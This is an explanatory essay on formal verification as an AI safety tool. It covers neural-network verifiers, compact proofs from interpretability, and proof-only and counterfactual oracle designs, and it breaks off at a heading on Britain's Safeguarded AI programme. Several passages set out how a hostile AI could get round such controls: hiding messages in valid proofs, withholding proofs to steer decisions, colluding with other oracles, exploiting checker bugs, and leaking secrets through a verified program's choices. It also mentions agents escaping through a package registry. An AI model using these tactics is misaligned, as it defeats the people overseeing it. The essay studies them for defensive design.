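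We want to prove that y is never negative when x is between 1 and 3. The simplest method calculates a range for each value. It puts h₁ between 2 and 4 and h₂ between 1 and 3, so y is between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3. This doesn't prove the claim, because the lower bound is negative. That bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which can't occur together because both grow with x.

A verifier can get a narrower range for y by splitting the range of x. For x between 1 and 2, and for x between 2 and 3, the same calculation puts y between 0 and 2, which is enough. The verifier can also track formulas instead of ranges. Here both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and y is (x + 1) − x = 1. The best verifiers combine these methods and run them on graphics processors. Verification gets difficult when many units could be either on or off, because n such units allow up to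 2ⁿ combinations.

For image classifiers, the usual claim is that a small change to one particular image doesn't change the answer. If x is the image and ε the largest permitted change, the claim is

for every x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, then x′ gets the same label as x.

In one standard test, an image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each may move up or down by at most one step on a scale of 255. Even if we count only whole steps, this allows 3³⁰⁷² images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, which is too many to test one by one. A proof covers all of them, but it doesn't show that the original label was right or that the network would recognise the same object from another angle.

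### Competition results

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 test problems on 553 networks, some of which appear in the table below.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable |
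| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The network gives suitable advice in specified situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | A slight change to an image doesn't change its label |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel value to all of them |

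The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. A proof about VGGNet16 is much easier if only one pixel value may change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. These networks label only about 60% of images correctly. Some openly available language models have around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as these vision transformers.

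The properties checked for ACAS Xu come closest to real safety properties. The network's five inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers can write rules that cover large ranges of situations. One rule, for instance, concerns the network's advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For most networks, nobody knows how to describe the relevant situations so exactly.

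The sentence classifier illustrates this difficulty. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

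α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at American universities, won again in 2026. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created with Claude Code in two months. In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had solved 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 claims and refuting 1,082, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

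Three of the seven verifiers in 2025 gave wrong answers or failed to supply a required counterexample, under the stricter of two ways of counting. Most of these cases came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim that its positive answers are proofs. A verifier that reports a claim as false has to give a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. No proof is required when it reports a claim as true, so the organisers usually notice a mistake only when another tool finds a counterexample. The long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

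Rounding causes another mismatch between model and machine. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. Since 2026 they have checked counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. This makes the competition fairer, but a network in use may run on different hardware.

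### Proofs based on understanding a network

Avigad and colleagues could prove their theorem because people had written the code with reasons in mind. Training sets a neural network's parameters without such reasons. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply them by working out from the parameters what method the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used this approach to shorten proofs about model performance.

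"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of lists to check by 64.

The parameters suggest that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can use this by considering each possible largest number and calculating how much the others could interfere in the worst case. It then has to cover only pairs or triples of numbers instead of whole lists. There are only 64³ = 262,144 triples, however long the lists are.

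The shorter proofs guaranteed less. Trying every list established an accuracy above 99%. A proof based on partial understanding guaranteed more than 90%, and the shortest proofs guaranteed less than 50%. The guarantees were weaker because the shorter proofs had to allow for errors that might not occur together, or at all, although the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged.

Gross and colleagues trace much of this loss to noise in the parameters, small irregularities that don't seem to serve any purpose. Suppose 100 such irregularities each change a result by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically total about 0.1. But a proof that doesn't track the direction of each change must allow for all of them going the same way, for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances build up from one layer to the next.

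Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that a more faithful understanding of the network led to better guarantees. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2024) later supported this by studying networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation of them produced proofs that were about three times faster than checking every case, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee. Trying to turn an explanation into a proof is therefore a good test of how much it explains, even if the proof has no other use.

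These tasks have exact right answers and few enough inputs to try them all. A threefold saving is also small compared with what a language model would require, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows more than 10⁴⁶ texts of ten fragments.

### Why frontier models are harder to verify

People can already verify much of the software around an AI system, such as the code that decides which files it may open, which messages it may send or when it must stop. They can keep this code small and easy to verify. The requirements are often exact, for example that no file may leave the machine without a valid approval. Someone still has to check the assumptions about hardware and the ways out of the system, but the proof covers this code however clever the AI is.

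The behaviour of a frontier model is much harder to verify, and the number of parameters is only one reason. Nobody has an exact specification for "never helps someone plan an attack", because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader knows and intends. Writing such a specification would require a model of people and the world as well as of the network. A narrower claim, such as that the model never outputs a certain password, is easy to specify, but no verifier can prove it if even one input makes the model reveal the password, and such an input may well exist. It would be much easier to verify a small filter that blocks the password from the model's output.

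The best reason to think this could change is that AI systems may soon do most of the work. They could study a network, propose explanations and search for proofs, and a checker would reject invalid proofs. Researchers could also train networks to be easier to verify, as they already do for some of the small networks in VNN-COMP, or replace part of a network with ordinary code that does the same job. Hickey's project suggests that the cost of writing proofs can fall quickly once agents write them.

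This would help a great deal if labour is the main obstacle. But an AI can find a short proof only if one exists. If much of what a frontier model does depends on billions of small irregularities that follow no simpler pattern, even a perfect prover may find nothing much shorter than trying every input. Nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour follows simpler patterns. A useful guarantee for even a small language model trained on ordinary text would be strong evidence that the approach can work for larger models, but the published work on compact proofs hasn't come close to that.

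## An AI that may output only proofs

People can restrict what a frontier model outputs instead of trying to verify the model itself. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an early version of this idea, the Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, because a superintelligent system could manipulate the people who read its answers.

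A proof-only oracle is a much stricter design. People choose a formal statement beforehand, and the AI may output only a proof of it. In the strictest version, a checker examines the proof, and people learn only whether it passed.

### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, reached this design in a dialogue on Arbital, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, Bob objects, and she then adds one restriction after another.

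| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | If its goals are wrong it may want to do something else, and an AI that can't act is less useful |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, with one radio link | It can manipulate the people who receive the answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
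| It answers with a few bits | It can signal through the timing of the answer |
| People control the timing, and ask which of two policies is better for escaping the danger from AI | It can choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI |
| It outputs proofs of predetermined theorems, a verifier reduces each to 0 or 1, and thermite destroys the verifier | This might work, but it is useless |

The question about two policies is meant to show that even a one-bit answer can do harm. Alice assumes that the AI can't make a deal with another AI that doesn't exist yet. Bob thinks it can, if each can predict what the other would do. The AI could then recommend the policy under which people later build an AI that serves its goals, and nobody could tell from the answer that this was the reason.

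A theorem is different because the verifier can check the answer. If the verifier is sound, a 1 means the statement has a proof, whatever the AI wants. Bob accepts that "this complete system might actually work".

### How much an answer can carry

A channel that can deliver N different messages carries at most log₂ N bits. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so they carry at most 20 bits, or two and a half characters of ordinary text at eight bits per character. A one-megabyte proof that people read carries up to 8 million bits, or a million characters, which is longer than most novels. At 30 characters a line, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take up about 510 megabytes.

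Most files of a given size aren't valid proofs, so the true capacity is lower. But a correct proof still leaves its author many choices:

```lean
theorem above_hundred : ∃ n : Nat, 100 < n :=
  ⟨72697680, by decide⟩
```

The theorem states that some number is greater than 100. The proof could use 101 as its example, but it uses 72,697,680, which spells HELP in standard character codes (72, 69, 76, 80). A longer number could encode a whole letter to the reader, and the kernel would still accept the proof. In a larger proof, the author can also choose the names, the method and the order of the steps. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 20! orders, enough to encode a 61-bit message.

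The number of bits limits how many outcomes the AI can choose between, but not how bad those outcomes are. If people use 20 verdicts to select one of a million prepared designs, and the AI can determine every verdict, the AI selects the design. But twenty bits are too few for a persuasive argument, so any harm has to come from something people had already decided to do in response to the verdicts.

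### What a refusal tells people

An AI can't get a sound checker to accept a statement that has no proof, but it can always withhold a proof it has found. Suppose engineers ask for safety proofs of two designs, A and B. The AI can prove both, but it submits nonsense for A, so the engineers build B. The AI has then chosen which design gets built, even though B meets its specification.

The AI can choose between giving and withholding a proof only for statements it can prove. Twenty verdicts therefore carry the full 20 bits only if the AI could have proved all twenty statements. If people can also tell a wrong proof from no answer, each question has three outcomes, and twenty questions carry nearly 32 bits. Timing can add about 9 bits per question if the AI can choose the second in which its answer appears within a ten-minute window, which gives it 600 options.

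Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, addressed both of these extra channels in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy humanity but cares even more about its own release. A filter accepts the genie's messages for ten minutes, then reports at a fixed time whether they included a valid proof. Silence and a wrong proof produce the same report. To discourage the genie from withholding a proof, its owner frees it if it succeeds and destroys it if it fails.

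### Getting the proof back from the verdicts

People who see only the verdict learn that a theorem is true but not why. Commenters on Christiano's post point out that famous proofs matter mostly for the methods they introduce, as with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which led to progress on a much broader conjecture. Destroying the proof also prevents anyone from running it through a better checker later. Keeping it sealed so that only checkers can read it would allow later checks, but someone would have to guard the file.

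Christiano proposed a way to recover a proof from verdicts alone. A new genie answers each question. The owner first asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a genie succeeds. Next the owner asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If that fails, the proof must begin with 1. The owner settles each remaining bit in the same way. The result should be the first proof, in dictionary order, of the shortest length the genies can manage, so no genie has chosen it. The commenter jimrandomh described the aim as removing all "degrees of freedom besides correctness".

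For example, suppose the shortest proofs of some statement are 010 and 110. Honest genies produce 010. But if the genies want people to read 110 because it contains a harmful message, the genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 stays silent. The owner concludes that no such proof exists, and the remaining questions lead to 110, so a single false refusal lets the genies choose the proof.

The genie that stayed silent is destroyed, so the scheme depends on no genie being willing to make that sacrifice. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the genies could coordinate without contact, because each can predict that the others are in the same situation. Christiano replied that a genie that cares most about its own fate gains nothing from this. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all. The scheme's incentives might still influence many actual systems, but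 he had wanted a guarantee, and nobody knew how to prove what such an agent would do.

The method would otherwise need surprisingly few questions. Asking about one bit at a time takes about two questions per bit, whereas this method takes only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. Forty of them find the length by repeated halving, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The other 40 find how many random conditions the proof can meet, each of which excludes about half of the remaining candidates. Once only one candidate is left, the filter can let the genie send the whole proof, because no other message would pass.

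A commenter on Arbital's page notes that a provability box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. Whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length can be written as a formula whose true-or-false variables represent the bits of the proof. People could therefore use the box for many non-mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a timetable or a circuit layout. The commenter also warns that a box that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway".

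### The machine, the checker and the theorems

These limits assume that the AI has no other way to affect the world. A proof-only oracle should be easier to isolate than the OpenAI agents that escaped through a package registry, because it needs only a statement and a library of earlier results, not an internet connection. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also by Christiano, proposes using cryptography to quarantine the AI so that all its output must pass through a filter. Neither approach proves that the hardware leaks nothing, and a model of the machine may omit some of its physics, such as the radio waves from the transistors that Bob mentions.

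The checker is harder to protect. People receive one bit, but the checker has to read the entire file, so a superintelligent author can use millions of bits to attack it. A soundness bug, like the ones behind the false Collatz disproof, would let the AI get a yes for a false statement, though people would still receive only one bit. If the file exploits an error in the code that reads it, the AI may take control of the checker's computer, and the one-bit limit would no longer hold. Destroying the checker after use helps only if the attack hasn't spread by then.

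A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that very good software has one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 396-line kernel like HOL Light's would have about a 4% chance of containing an error. The estimate leaves out the operating system, the processor and the code that reads the proof file. It also counts only errors that people eventually noticed, and a superintelligent AI might find others. Still, people could choose a verified checker, such as Milawa or Candle, and a simple logic, because a proof-only oracle doesn't have to support the libraries that mathematicians have built for Lean.

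People also have to choose the theorems, because any theorem the AI proposes is a message to people. Near the end of the dialogue, Alice suggests that the AI could outline a trustworthy kind of AI and prove something about it. This worries Bob a lot, because the outline could contain a flaw that nobody recognises, and the proof would make people more willing to build that AI.

### Whether the device would be useful

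Bob calls the device useless because he wants something that would end the danger from superintelligent AI, at least for a while. He thinks an AI that could act in the world and build nanotechnology might do this by protecting people from other AIs. A question-answering AI, or oracle, could do the same only by designing such a system, and that design would be just as hard to make safe. He argues that if an oracle is only 0.01% safer than an AI that acts, the gain in safety isn't worth the loss of usefulness.

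He also draws on experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Researchers there had almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted to prove, except for perhaps seven days at a time. He says a proof-only oracle would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades but MIRI's work by only a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems.

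Events have partly confirmed this. Alice's example question for the oracle is whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Alpöge and Claude answered it in November 2026, and the answer has not made people safer from AI.

The objection is much weaker for software. The seL4 team spent far more time on the proof than on the kernel. With a proof-only oracle, the team could have written the same code and specification and asked for the proof. A yes would have been enough, because the team would then run its own code, to which the AI would have contributed only one bit. Part of the danger from AI comes from attacks on insecure software, so such verdicts would directly reduce that danger.

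An answer of "no" would have been less useful. The seL4 team found many errors in the C code while working on the proof, but a "no" wouldn't have shown where any of them were. The team could have narrowed the search by writing a statement for each function and asking about each one separately, but this would have required more work on specifications and given the AI one more bit of output per function.

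Software proofs don't fully answer Bob either, because they don't prevent another developer from building an AI without restrictions. That is a reason not to rely on a restricted AI alone, but few safety measures would end the danger by themselves. Bob's demand that people explain how they intend to use a restricted AI is more convincing than his verdict, and people can now explain clearly how they would use one to prove things about existing programs.

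### A program delivered with its proof

The engineers could also ask the AI to write the program. They would then run a file that may be as large as a proof, although they may not read it.

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that assigns meetings to rooms. The specification requires that every meeting gets a room and that no two meetings share one at the same time. The AI delivers a program and a correct proof that it meets the specification. For ten meetings in ten rooms at the same hour, the specification allows 10! = 3,628,800 assignments. By choosing among them, the program can send a message of more than 21 bits, enough for a six-digit door code. If it runs on a computer where it can read the company's door codes, it could publish one every hour in the list of rooms, and the proof would remain valid.

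The company could strengthen the specification by requiring the assignment to depend only on the list of meetings, which would stop the program from leaking door codes this way. The AI could still have built a fixed message into the program when writing it. To prevent this too, the specification has to determine the output completely, for example by assigning rooms in numerical order to meetings in alphabetical order.

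Even then, the proof doesn't constrain anything the specification omits. This may include how long the program takes, how much memory it uses, whether it also writes to other files, and what it does with input that violates the stated assumptions. People can probably list most of what matters for a room planner, but when the program is itself an AI, they can't specify the behavior that worries them most.

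Definitions written by the AI widen the channel too, because people have to read them. To keep the channel narrow, people have to write the program, definitions and statement themselves and ask the AI only for the proof.

### Oracles that make predictions

A proof checker cannot confirm the answers to most questions that people would like to ask a powerful AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for such questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some answer would lead people to release it.

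Their counterfactual oracle makes predictions and earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Occasionally, at random, an erasure hides the prediction o from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see the true value F. Let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is then

R = −I · (F − o)².

The oracle maximises its expected reward by predicting the average value of F in the cases where an erasure happens. Manipulating readers would not increase its reward, because it receives none when someone reads its output.

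Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company's profit was a fixed number. If the prediction was published, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual prediction is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, as intended. An oracle rewarded for its published predictions could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

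In the experiment, a small network trained with the rule learned what was expected from the mathematics. The design also assumes that a superintelligent system would care only about this reward and couldn't manipulate the automatic scoring, and the experiment can't establish either assumption. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning.

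The low-bandwidth oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper may choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. But combining safe answers can be dangerous. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but need one of 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the oracles can collude by each supplying half of a harmful message. The design is therefore safe only if people can check each answer and settle its reward before asking the next question, and if the oracle cares only about its next reward.

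A proof-only oracle nearly meets the condition that each answer can be settled, because the checker can confirm a proof at once. But when the oracle gives no proof, the checker can't determine whether one was impossible to find or deliberately withheld, so the genies could collude by withholding proofs.

### Verified superintelligence

Christian Szegedy helped to discover that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. According to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he sees formal reasoning as a robust path to AI safety, because language models' informal reasoning is prone to errors and subversion. Machine-checked mathematics would also provide reliable training data for models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

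The company Math, Inc. makes similar claims in *A new dawn*. It predicts that AI agents will formalise all of mathematics, invent new definitions and then produce verified software for complex systems. It expects this to provide scaffolding for verified agents and ultimately "superintelligence aligned by default".

The evidence so far supports the claims about mathematics. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s agent, Gauss, received only the paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since been verified. But Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. says that in many areas Lean still lacks the building blocks to formalise proofs at all. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2026), a speaker from a mathematics programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, praised the progress of 2025 but noted that people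 had checked and corrected the translations. The speaker also listed whether a formalisation is the same as the original among the open challenges.

None of this is evidence for alignment by default. Szegedy's programme and the proof-only oracle both rely on a checker, but the oracle is meant to be safe because it can do so little. Math, Inc. wants agents that write software, create definitions and improve themselves, which opens every channel that Alice closed. Math, Inc. recognises that a proof isn't enough, since it requires solutions to satisfy informal requirements as well as formal specifications. But its page doesn't explain how anyone would check the informal requirements if the AI wanted to deceive them.

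Hack VC's *Why we invested in Math Inc* describes a plan that gives the AI even more freedom. It argues that wherever software must not fail, "a proof is the product". The agent is supposed to take in the source material, "infer the spec" and prove the software correct. This could be very convenient for old software that nobody has specified. But an AI that infers the specification also chooses the theorem it proves, so its proof would be valid even if the specification contained a mistake or a deliberate omission.

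Szegedy proposes to rely on long-term stability to answer the complaint that nobody can verify machine translations into Lean, presumably because a wrong definition will eventually cause trouble in the results that depend on it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich called the idea very interesting in a January 2026 discussion archived by the Lean community (2026). It could work well for definitions that thousands of later theorems use. But a specification for one new system may have no later theorems to expose its mistakes, and the system's owners may want to switch it on as soon as the proof is ready.

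## Requiring a proof of safety before an AI acts

A proof-only oracle can't drive a car or run a power grid. To use an AI for such tasks and still rely on proofs, people could let it propose programs or actions and carry out only those that come with a proof of safety. The AI would then affect the world far more than an oracle does, so the specification would have to cover far more.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose this for all powerful AI and for the hardware it runs on. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works on AI safety at Beneficial AI Research. Their argument goes roughly like this:

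1. Testing can show that a system is unsafe, but a system that passes every test may still have a flaw that a smarter adversary will find.
2. No adversary, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.
3. Checking a proof is cheap, and AI will soon make it cheap to find one.
4. So dangerous hardware should run only programs that carry a proof of safety. People can rely on the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

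Testing is weak evidence even without an adversary. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) infer that a hypothetical self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Conditions can also change after the test. For instance, human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

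The claim about provable impossibility is true of the system the proof describes, but the actual machine may differ. Verified distributed systems have lost data because of such differences.

The forecast that proofs would become easier to find has held up best. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro could cite a program from Meta that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one library. Three years later, Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. *Provably safe systems* supports its optimism partly with simple arithmetic. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, a blind search may have to try 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A prover that guesses the right halfway statement can search for the two halves separately, which takes at most 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ tries, or about 2.1 million. Guessing that statement is the hard part, and language models have turned out to be good at it.

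### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for modest properties, such as correct memory use.

Suppose a server runs programs written by strangers and lets the programs read only a table with 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99. One program divides a whole number x by 100 and reads the entry whose number is the remainder.

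1. The stranger sends the program together with a proof.
2. The server works out, from the program itself, what must be true for it to obey the rule. Here the remainder must be below 100 for every x.
3. The server checks the proof of exactly that statement, and runs the program only if the check succeeds.

In Lean, the proof would be

```lean
theorem read_in_bounds (x : Nat) : x % 100 < 100 := by
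  omega
```

If someone alters the program in transit so that it divides by 101, the server works out a different statement, `x % 101 < 100`. This is false for x = 100, so no proof of it can pass a sound checker. The server doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A digital signature identifies the author but doesn't show what the program does.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method from memory use to requirements such as an AI never lying, escaping or inventing bioweapons. They divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do all of this except writing the specification, which people would do with its help. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone without valid credentials from getting into a computer.

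More controversially, as they admit, they don't expect the finished programs to be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. A neural network would learn the task, and another program would translate what it had learned into ordinary code. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well. Each small change to a parameter changes the output slightly, so the training program can work out which changes would improve the network. Once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as fast.

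In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers and an automatic tool produced Python code that does the same. The verification language Dafny then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. But addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm, which may not be true of most of what a language model does. *Provably safe systems* also raises the worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can put its own knowledge into code, and some researchers would consider that too late.

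### Hardware that checks the proof

A server that checks proofs gives no protection from an AI that runs on another computer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and machines that act only after checking compliance with a formal specification. If someone tampers with this hardware, it erases its cryptographic keys and stops working. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for a specification together with the secure hardware that enforces it. A meta-contract would control changes to other contracts, for example by requiring a particular voting procedure.

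They apply this to a terrorist group that wants to release an artificial virus. The group needs an AI to design the virus, chips to run the AI, a laboratory machine to make the DNA and drones to spread the virus. Under their proposal, none of these would operate without a proof, so the attack would fail even if the group got past some of the checks.

Some of these checks are much harder than others. A chip that requires a valid certificate for every program only has to examine data, but a design program that requires proof that a virus is safe for humans would need a theory of how the human body reacts to it.

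No one has built general-purpose hardware of this kind, and *Provably safe systems* lists the framework for it among its open problems. A proof about a chip depends on a model of its physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. The scheme also needs a global standard, because an AI can run on chips from any manufacturer that doesn't take part, or on the millions of ordinary chips that already exist.

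### Whether it is the only path

In the subtitle of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which, unlike his incompleteness theorems, guarantees that certain proofs exist. If a claim is true in every structure that satisfies some axioms, then the axioms prove it. They argue that because computers have only finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI may well find it.

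If a single computer with a complete description is safe, then a proof of its safety exists. Showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem, because one could in principle check every state. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find or store, so a machine can be safe even though nobody will ever prove it.

An attack can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a computer opens to whoever enters a secret 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and one of them works, so "no stranger can get in" is false and has no proof. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, roughly a billion times the age of the universe. Cryptographers deal with this by assuming a limit on how much the attacker can compute, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the same methods. But many proofs in cryptography also assume that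 some problem, such as factorising large numbers, is hard. Nobody has proved this, although people rely on cryptography to protect their bank accounts.

The completeness theorem provides even less for claims about the outside world. If the axioms about a laboratory don't prove that it is safe, then some model of the axioms contains an accident, but that model needn't match our world. For example, if the axioms leave out the fact that the laboratory door is locked, there is a model in which it's open.

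Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument that doesn't depend on Gödel. They accept that infrastructure might be safe without a proof, but point out that people would then have to judge its safety from evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. This is a good reason to prefer proofs wherever people can get them, but it doesn't show that every other approach fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both men co-wrote with others in 2024, concedes that its family of methods "may not be the only route". The alternative it describes is to make the AI's own decision rules understandable and prove things about them directly.

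### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements on a system, so a specification may include more than the requirement that a particular bad event never happens.

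Without a world model, people can prove things only about what a system outputs. For example, they could prove that a drug-design program never outputs a molecule from a forbidden list, but they would need a model of human biology to prove that its molecules never poison anyone.

Each component comes in grades, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
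|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0–5 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification, 0–7 | None | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier, 0–10 | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

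Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or above. At grade 8, a test covers a known share of the possible states. At grade 9, the verifier puts an upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. They consider grade 9 sufficient when there is a formal proof, since people can trust a simple checker without understanding the proof.

One system can combine models of different rigour. A self-driving car might have a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of pedestrians. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. This approach can handle Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the probabilities, and it keeps the model simple. But if the set includes pedestrians who jump in front of the car,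 it may be impossible to prove the car safe unless it stays parked.

### One decision on a power grid

Suppose a city gets its electricity from a local power station and two transmission lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts. Every five minutes, a neural network proposes how much the station should produce. The station is producing 300 megawatts, and the network proposes 200 because power from outside is cheaper. A gatekeeper between the network and the station runs the verifier.

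- **World model:** Over the next five minutes the city will use between 660 and 720 megawatts. Each line fails with a probability of at most 1 in a million, and both fail with a probability of at most 1 in a billion.
- **Specification:** The probability that a line has to carry more than 500 megawatts, or that both lines fail, is at most 1 in 100 million.
- **Verifier:** It accepts a proposal only with a proof of that bound.

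At 200 megawatts, the lines may have to bring in 720 − 200 = 520 megawatts. Two lines can do that easily, but if one fails, the other can't carry the load. Under the model, the probability of this could be as high as 2 in a million, which is 200 times the limit, so the bound can't be proved and the gatekeeper blocks the proposal.

If the station stays at 300 megawatts, the lines bring in at most 420, which either line can carry alone. Only a double failure would violate the specification, and its probability is at most 1 in a billion, so this choice has a proof of safety. The network could also propose running the station at 220 megawatts. The lines would then carry at most 500, and the city would get most of the saving.

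Blocking an action isn't always safe. If the forecast had allowed for 850 megawatts, leaving the station at 300 could also have overloaded a line. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system into a safe state, and a monitor that checks whether the world model still fits the observations. If the meters show 730 megawatts, the model is wrong and the backup takes over.

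Small risks add up. A year has 105,120 five-minute periods, so decisions that each meet the limit could together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Errors in the model can add much more. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the proven claim holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in a million, this gives 90% for a year. The possible risk from a wrong model is then about 10%, a hundred times what the specification allows. The verifier can't supply ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience, much as they do for systems without proofs.

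### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

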